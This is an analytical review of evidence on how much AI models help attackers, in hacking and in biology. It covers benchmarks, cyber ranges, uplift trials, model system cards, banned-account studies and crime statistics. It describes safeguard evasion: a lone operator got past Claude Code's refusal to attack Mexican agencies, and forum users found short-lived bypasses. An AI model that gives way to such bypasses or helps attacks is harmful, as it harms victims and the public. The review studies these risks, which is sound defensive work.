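To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI also found that several of the comparisons behind sceptics' claims that the two models were equally good had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. It lists Mythos Preview at 100 per cent on the benchmark of blockchain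 programs used by Xiao and colleagues, whose ten models had exploited about half of the programs.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that searched their software with the model, so they were also searching much harder. If, for example, spending rose tenfold while the number of flaws rose to 3.6 times the baseline, the cost of finding each flaw would have nearly tripled.

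The heavily audited software curl provides a small test with less of this problem, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The security start-up AISLE reported that small open models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's ability, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

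Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. These improvements can matter as much as finding more flaws. If a specialist at $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, checking costs $500 per real flaw when one report in five is genuine, but $125 when four in five are. A model that can build a working exploit does much of that checking itself.

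Attackers who use publicly known flaws don't have to find their own, so better exploitation directly lowers the cost of attacking systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many such systems now or will be able to very soon.

Tests by the security company XBOW, described by CyberScoop, suggest that a company's own website is less protected than one might expect by the fact that outside attackers usually can't read its code, which should make new flaws harder to find. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than an earlier model did with it, and being able to try things on the running system mattered more than reading the code.

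### What undefended test systems leave out

AISI notes that the cyber ranges behind the most striking results lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. CAISI adds that the 32-step network was deliberately built with a path to its end, which a real network may not have. The agent also starts with access to the network, so the cost of getting in, for example by phishing, is extra. The tests also leave out what happens after the takeover, such as extorting a payment and laundering it.

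Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the intruder out. An attack that would otherwise succeed 65 per cent of the time would succeed 34 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.98³²). With a 5 per cent chance per step, it would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. At $85 a run, the cost per success would rise from $131 to about $250 in the first case and $670 in the second. Those are still low prices for access to a company network, but they cover only the model's fees. An intruder who gets caught may also lose servers, stolen passwords and the chance to try the same target again, all of which are worth more than those fees.

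The chance of detection depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the defender's. An agent that tries everything quickly will set off more alarms than a patient human, and the stray probing in Yu and colleagues' trial suggests this is a real weakness. But an agent that finishes in an hour leaves defenders little time to react. Nobody can tell from an undefended range which effect is larger.

Yu and colleagues' network was somewhat more realistic, because the testers began outside it and faced a firewall that screens web traffic. Seven of the 20 testers with the agent still failed to get inside. This may be partly because they used a cheaper model, so the result doesn't measure how much the extra protection helped.

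Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond to it, although such tests cost more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its own ranges. The 15-fold saving in the example above therefore applies to small, weakly protected networks where the attacker already has a foothold. The saving can't be calculated for well-defended networks because these tests don't provide a success rate for them.

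## Biology: written tasks, attack plans and laboratory work

An agent that takes over a test network does most of what a real intruder would do. Biological tests are much less like a real attack, because researchers cannot let volunteers make or release anything dangerous. They use questions that people answer on a computer, attack plans that nobody carries out, and laboratory work with harmless materials. Laboratory work is the closest of these to a real attack, and AI has so far helped beginners much less with it than with tasks on a computer.

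### Questions and design tasks on a computer

AI models answer many biology questions better than specialists do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own fields (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can use such knowledge. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that took up to 13 hours. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

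Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer, so it is larger than the increase in accuracy. The share of right answers was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. If both groups spent the same time on each question, AI cut the labour per right answer by about 70 per cent.

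Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in work with viruses, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, experts 22.2 per cent and novices without AI 5.1 per cent. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

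On most tests, however, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, experts scored 32.5 and the best model alone scored 49.2. Novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, but they had several models to choose from, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers. The participants did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 27.8 to 21.1 per cent. A few of them noticed that its questions were available online, which may have contributed to the difference.

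AI gave no advantage on one set of virology tasks, where novices scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. Everyone had received the research paper that the tasks drew on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search for the information. If so, part of AI's value on the other tests came from finding information, and an attacker who already has the right document would benefit less. But the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks, and the models sometimes refused to help.

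The estimate depends on a small sample of possible attackers. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, which make up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it.

The novices were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they scored about 45 per cent with AI and 35 per cent without it. In a laboratory, a wrong decision can waste weeks. If a procedure required three such decisions in a row and novices got each one right 45 per cent of the time, they would get all three right only 9 per cent of the time.

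Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone. But this figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and people may not mention a refusal that delayed them by a minute. Access has also changed since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research must apply.

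### Attack plans on paper

Writing an attack plan is harder than answering separate questions, because the steps have to fit together. In a 2024 RAND study, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). That year, OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to the model, accuracy scores were 0.88 points out of ten higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

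Both studies used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They were also too small to rule out a useful gain. If half of the biologists in OpenAI's study had the model, there were 25 people in each group, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

Gupta and colleagues' study of 527 people was much larger. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants planned as a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, they played a smuggler with $75,000. The table shows how experts rated the model's advice and the plans people wrote with it. Each probability is the lowest average estimate from any group of graders.

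| Domain | Advice rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | no |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | not assessed | no |

Expert-level advice did not reliably lead to better plans. Experts rated the advice equally highly in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans passed the threshold for material uplift. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. Gupta and colleagues infer that a company has to test each domain separately, because a model's general ability doesn't predict where it will help.

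The model may still have helped planners despite the biological result. The comparison of new plans included 49 people with the model and 90 without it, and a study of that size would often miss a gain smaller than half a standard deviation, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The result also applies only to one model, tested before its release. Amazon then added training and content filters aimed at the radiological problem, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. All the probabilities in the table are the opinions of experts who read the plans, and nobody carried the plans out.

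### Trained biologists with newer models

Anthropic has tested people with much more training. The system card, a report it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, which graders marked against a 96-point checklist. Participants using a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 64 per cent of the points, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratio of 1.7 is imprecise because the Mythos group had only 12 people and the internet group had six.

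The serious mistakes are weaker evidence of uplift than the points. Graders also checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best protocol had two, so none from either model would have worked as written. If every error takes equally long to find and fix, repairs would take about a third less time with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6.

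Small differences between models in these trials may not mean much. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times as an agent, without a biologist. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical errors and scored at least as well as the median protocol from the biologists who used the model. A biologist's sixteen hours of work therefore seem to have added little, much as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study added little to the models' answers.

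In another trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed, and considered the results similar to those from earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. That makes a bad plan longer and more convincing to its author, so an attacker could lose more time than they would without help.

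More recent system cards rely more on experts' ratings. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, the same as Mythos Preview had received from the experts who tested it, and none of the experts gave either model a 4. Such ratings are a poor measure of savings, because an expert could call the time saved "meaningful" whether it was an afternoon or a month, and nobody did the same work without the model for comparison.

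The September card also describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The results suggest a model can replace much of the knowledge that separates one trained biologist from another. Because every team had the model, the exercise doesn't measure how much more it helps than the internet alone.

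OpenAI also used expert testing for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two leading pandemic scientists who judged the model weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Anthropic's newest model stays below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

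### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 beginners shows how much of this help carries over to physical work. The trial and Zhang and colleagues' study used models from the same period, so better models can't explain why AI helped more on the computer tasks. The table combines the trial's results with task-by-task figures from a summary published by Active Site, which ran the trial.

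| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core task) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing. The success rate was 1.25 times as high with AI, so each success took about 20 per cent fewer participants. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.059 in a test that looked only for an improvement. People with AI also finished the task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it. That difference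 is significant, but leaving out the people who gave up weakens the randomisation.

Too few people finished the harder tasks to give a useful estimate for each one. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect. If AI doesn't change the cost of an attempt, the best estimate is that it lowers the cost per success by 30 per cent, but the interval runs from a 62 per cent decrease to a 35 per cent increase.

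AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task also fails all its later steps.

Small gains at each step could in principle add up to a large one. If AI made each of three necessary tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the gains multiplied, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial's main result is evidence against a gain that large, since the interval for all three core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62.

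The DNA task explains much of that disappointing result. Active Site's percentages correspond to 14 people with AI and nine without it who produced the virus. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus but didn't finish the core tasks must have failed to assemble the DNA. That happened to ten of the 14 people with AI and four of the nine without it. (The researchers supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so people could do that task without having assembled any.)

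### What forecasters and participants expected

Forecasters expected 12 per cent of beginners to finish the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent to finish them with it, or about nine people in the internet group and 21 in the AI group. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished. The forecasters therefore somewhat overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI and greatly overestimated how many would succeed with it.

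The trial rules out the expected 15-point gain, because an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 6 points. It doesn't quite rule out the expected ratio of 2.25, but more than doubling a very low chance would still leave it low.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how cells should look or how to hold an instrument, which are hard to explain in text.

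The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos gave a more favourable result for AI, but it was far too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked laboratory employees with no bench experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, using the internet either alone or with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four with AI and three without.

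A final chemical test found the protein in samples from only three people with AI and two without it. Including second attempts, the AI group made seven attempts and the internet group nine, an average of 2.3 attempts per confirmed success with AI and 4.5 without it. But one more success in the internet group would have lowered its figure to 3. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and makes the comparison hard to interpret. Some people with AI complained that its long answers slowed them down.

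### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the trial in Boston as evidence that AI can't replace hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a partly different explanation. The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, compared the participants' chats with the models against their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting bench work. A model should be able to help with such choices if it has the necessary information.

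Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. The team originally counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered extra materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones. When the team counted what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had an approach that could have worked. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent. Under the original count, the success rate was 21 per cent.

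Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 chose an approach that couldn't work, and 17 of the other 29 failed even though their approach could have worked. Bad choices and laboratory errors seem to have mattered about equally, but a trial that records only the final outcome can't distinguish between them.

Better advice might have raised the completion rate from 16 per cent to about 32 per cent at most. This assumes that all 60 had chosen a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, so that about 25 of the 77 completed the task. It is an upper estimate because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Better advice would have made no difference if everyone who chose badly would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

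Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. Both improvements matter most to beginners, who are the least able to recognise a wrong answer or ask a precise question. The effect of AI is therefore probably larger now than it was in Boston. But the reanalysis tested only the models' advice, so a new laboratory trial would have to measure how many beginners follow the better advice and still fail at the laboratory work.

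Wrong advice also doesn't explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group on this task, since people without AI had to make the same choices and 18 per cent of them succeeded. The 2025 models evidently offered little advantage here over what people could find themselves. Hong and colleagues noticed the same thing in the requests for materials, which the AI group submitted sooner but got right about as often as the internet group.

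### How hard it is to learn laboratory skills

Researchers call skills that are hard to write down or teach "tacit knowledge". If lack of such knowledge is the main obstacle to a biological attack, better text from a chatbot will help attackers little. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term groups easy skills with difficult ones. They work at SecureBio, and Mak also took part in the reanalysis.

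Jia and colleagues rank the skills by how long they take to learn. They think a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. They think learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for beginners, but they consider basic skills a weak barrier because instructions are widely available and many procedures tolerate mistakes. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only those basic skills.

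The trial in Boston supports the first part of this argument. Within eight weeks and without a teacher, about four in five people learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. Participants did much worse on longer procedures. Only 12 per cent of the internet group produced the virus, and 7 per cent finished the core tasks. These low rates don't contradict Jia and colleagues, because eight weeks is at the short end of the time they allow for learning a whole procedure, and a determined attacker might take a year.

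Some of their other evidence is weaker. They point out that thousands of students, including high-school students, compete every year in iGEM, where teams engineer biological systems. But people who learn in teams and at schools usually have someone to correct them. A person working alone in secret would be more like the participants in Boston, but without the free equipment and materials.

Anthropic's trials partly support the opposite view. The company emphasises that even with a protocol that earned full marks, a large gap would remain between protocol and result, because experts also find the procedure difficult. The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. For a demanding procedure, lack of practical experience could remain the main obstacle however much information a chatbot provides, while for an easier one a beginner may need only sound instructions and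 enough time.

Automation could remove the need for hands-on skill altogether. According to the system card that Turner quotes, the company Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, in a simulation using harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes over what would have been several weeks of work. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, which few attackers have. Someone with access to one would be limited mainly by the facility's checks on its users, rather than by their own skill. OpenAI has not yet set a level of performance on this test that it would consider worrying.

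### Whether trained people matter more

Most research on biological uplift concerns novices, since their most obvious obstacle is lack of skill. But trained people start much closer to success, can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. When Anthropic red-teamed Mythos 5.1, it observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their work.

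The critical errors that Anthropic counted in its virology trial can illustrate the difference. Suppose someone notices and fixes each critical error in a protocol with probability r, independently of the others. If the protocol has k such errors, the chance that they fix all of them is r^k. The table uses the average number of critical errors for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with invented values of r for an expert and a beginner.

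| Reader of the protocol | Chance of fixing each error | No critical error left, with 6.6 errors | No critical error left, with 4.3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 23% | 38% |
| Beginner | 30% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

The better model multiplies the beginner's chance of producing a usable protocol by 16, a gain of about half a percentage point, and the expert's by only 1.7, a gain of 15 points. It would therefore take about 29 beginners to add as many usable protocols as one expert, although ratios alone would make the beginners look like the greater concern.

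Beginners could still matter more if enough of them tried. Far more people lack training than have it, and a trained biologist often has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. But trained people are not rare. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Anthropic assesses both dangers. Its lower threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and its higher one concerns replacing scarce specialists in developing new ones. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it is not certain of this, and has concluded that the model does not reach the higher one.

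The evidence on whether experts gain more from AI than novices is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy rose more than three times as much for biologists with doctorates as for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least. One cautioned that people may simply miss the model's mistakes outside their own field.

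There appears to be no published randomised trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory. Such a trial could give a clearer answer than the one in Boston, because more people would succeed without AI. If half of the comparison group finished the tasks, a trial with 76 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.43-fold improvement, almost the same as the effect that Hong and colleagues estimated for beginners but could not distinguish from chance. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students, though 150 of them with eight weeks free would probably be harder to find.

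## What crime and abuse records show

Trials and benchmarks measure how much AI could save an attacker. If attackers are saving this much in practice, crime records might show more attacks, new attackers or greater losses. Biological attacks are too rare for counts to be useful, so the useful records cover hacking and fraud. Reported hacking rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and investigators found AI tools behind some of the attacks, but nobody has established how much of the rise is due to AI.

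### Why the link is loose

A lower cost per attempt leads to more attacks only if attackers spend what they save on further attacks. A gang that can launder only a limited amount of money each month may keep the savings and attack no more often. Criminals can also switch methods, so one kind of attack becomes more common while another declines and the total hardly changes.

Official figures also depend on detection and reporting. If victims report one fraud in ten one year and one in eight the next, recorded losses rise by 25 per cent even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Companies that start looking harder for intruders will find more of them, including some who broke in the year before.

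Investigators can seldom tell whether an attacker used AI, because a person could also have written the same email or program. AI may also make it harder to work out who is attacking. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI evens out the habits of language and code that analysts use to recognise a group, so new attackers are hard to tell from old ones.

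Even a count limited to attacks by AI users can be misleading. CSIS cites an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If that category covers every attack by a group known to use AI, the count rises whenever an established group adopts AI, even if the group attacks no more often. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks in each of two years, and groups that use AI make 10 of them in the first year and 19 in the second. Attacks by AI users rise 90 per cent while the total stays the same.

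### What banned accounts used AI for

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, which victims and the police usually can't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods.

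| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling security tools | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Much of this is preparation, such as writing malware and making it harder to detect. Few accounts used AI to move through a network they had already broken into, although AI agents have since done this in simulated networks.

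Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker, including how clear the malicious intent is, how skilled the person seems and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the attacker used it, with more points for tools that can automate actions. The last 30 are for actual or potential damage. Claude grades the attacker's skill from the prompts and tools, and automated classifiers supply part of the damage score.

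The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. If each half contains about 416 accounts, chance can't explain the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could in principle explain all of it. The share would have risen this much without any change in attackers' behaviour if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones.

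The scoring method could have a similar effect. Because the score includes what the model can contribute, the same request may score higher with a newer, more capable model. A few extra points would be enough to move an account just below a boundary up a level.

There are some signs that behaviour really changed. Attempts to list the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9 per cent between the two halves and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent, while tool building fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. This suggests that attackers were using AI more often inside networks they had already entered. But the shifts were much smaller than the jump in risk levels, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves.

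Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The study is weak evidence for this, because they selected the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts for having detailed enough records. It leaves out attackers who used only other companies' models or ran open-weight models themselves, and those who avoided detection, who may be more skilled. It also has no baseline for what these attackers would have managed without AI.

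### The surge of autumn 2026

The clearest official statement about AI-assisted attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that organisations in several sectors had reported intruders using software intended for authorised security tests that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because this software is widely available and works with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

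This is direct evidence that criminals use AI agents, because the software is noisy enough for defenders to recognise. That also makes these attacks easier to notice than others, and the agency could easily miss a quieter AI tool. The agency has not published a count, so nobody outside it can work out how large the rise was or whether the new attacks replaced older kinds.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Both findings are consistent with AI making known attacks cheaper rather than making new ones possible.

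Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Since the later statement dates the rise in attacks to September, reports of the attacks may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives the number of reports of personal data leaked through unauthorised access.

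| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The total since April had already reached 2,094, while Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. The figures are preliminary and exclude sectors such as finance and telecommunications, whose companies report to other authorities.

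However, one attack can produce many reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press article, describes a private survey that found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of cloud services to businesses until the summer. The number began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. A November breach at one provider affected about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that intrusion would produce more reports than the regulator received in the six and a half months covered by its table. Part of October's jump may therefore come from a few attacks on shared suppliers.

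*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's table doesn't show which attacks involved AI. The timing matches the British account, so AI probably contributed. But a few groups that had found a profitable kind of supplier to attack could have produced much the same figures without it.

### Recorded flaws and exploited ones

AI has had a more obvious effect on the number of known software flaws. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an identifier called a CVE number. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's German article *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of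 the discoveries to Anthropic, but KIberblick notes that many other researchers and companies also search code with AI tools.

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed near 1.4 per cent. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number recorded doubles. If 1.4 per cent held in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026.

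The share of recorded flaws that have been exploited is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, carries a warning against calculating it. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds to the recorded flaws but not to the exploited ones. The scoreboard listed 57,883 recorded flaws for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. The November totals imply more than 16,000 a month since the end of August. Many of the year's flaws are therefore only weeks old, and attackers have had little time to use them.

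Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is counting. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoys that VulnCheck set up to imitate a medical-records program. Attackers began using five of the program's flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers, and VulnCheck eventually saw attacks on eight. None of the program's flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days from only 12 internet addresses, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

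In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1 per cent refers to flaws discovered with AI, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to exploit flaws found without it, which matters just as much for the cost of an attack.

### What criminals discuss on forums

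If AI were turning beginners into capable criminals, some of them would probably talk about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such discussions on underground forums and found few. From a database of 100 million posts, they selected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, and studied about 3,200 of them closely. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, incorrectly describes the study as an analysis of all 100 million posts. The researchers later studied 575 threads from an additional sample that runs to 10 July 2026.

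In the main period, beginners gained little from AI and found ready-made scripts more useful. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding. After late 2024, forum users struggled to get around the safeguards of mainstream models, and the methods they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help by making misuse harder, even when people can evade them.

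AI spread furthest in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little each time, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. But AI also reduced the income from these schemes. Forum users complained that AI summaries in search results took visitors away from their websites, and that potential victims of romance scams were talking to chatbots instead. AI may therefore have lowered these criminals' costs without raising their profits.

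From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for general programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people who completed a project with AI then failed to make money from it. Hughes and colleagues found no empirical evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

They argue that real gains would have led to a trade in AI tools and tutorials on the forums. This is a reasonable test for specialised criminal software, but a weaker one for agents that anyone can get from a mainstream company. When people asked for certain automated tools, other users usually told them to use the mainstream products. Successful criminals also have little reason to share their methods, and professional gangs may avoid forums that anyone can join. The study's data end about two months before the reported rise, so they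 don't contradict the NCSC's account.

### Lone attackers

CSIS describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 using Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude Code initially refused, but the operator got past the refusal and began the live attack within 40 minutes. AI sped up the work and scouted hundreds of servers, though the operator was already capable and directed every stage.

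Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that another lone attacker used AI to complete a cloud intrusion in 72 hours. The security company Sygnia thinks this would normally have taken weeks. If that means three weeks, the attack took a seventh of the usual time. But Sygnia observed only the attack with AI, so the saving depends on its estimate of how long the intrusion would have taken without it. Labour costs also depend on hours worked rather than elapsed time.

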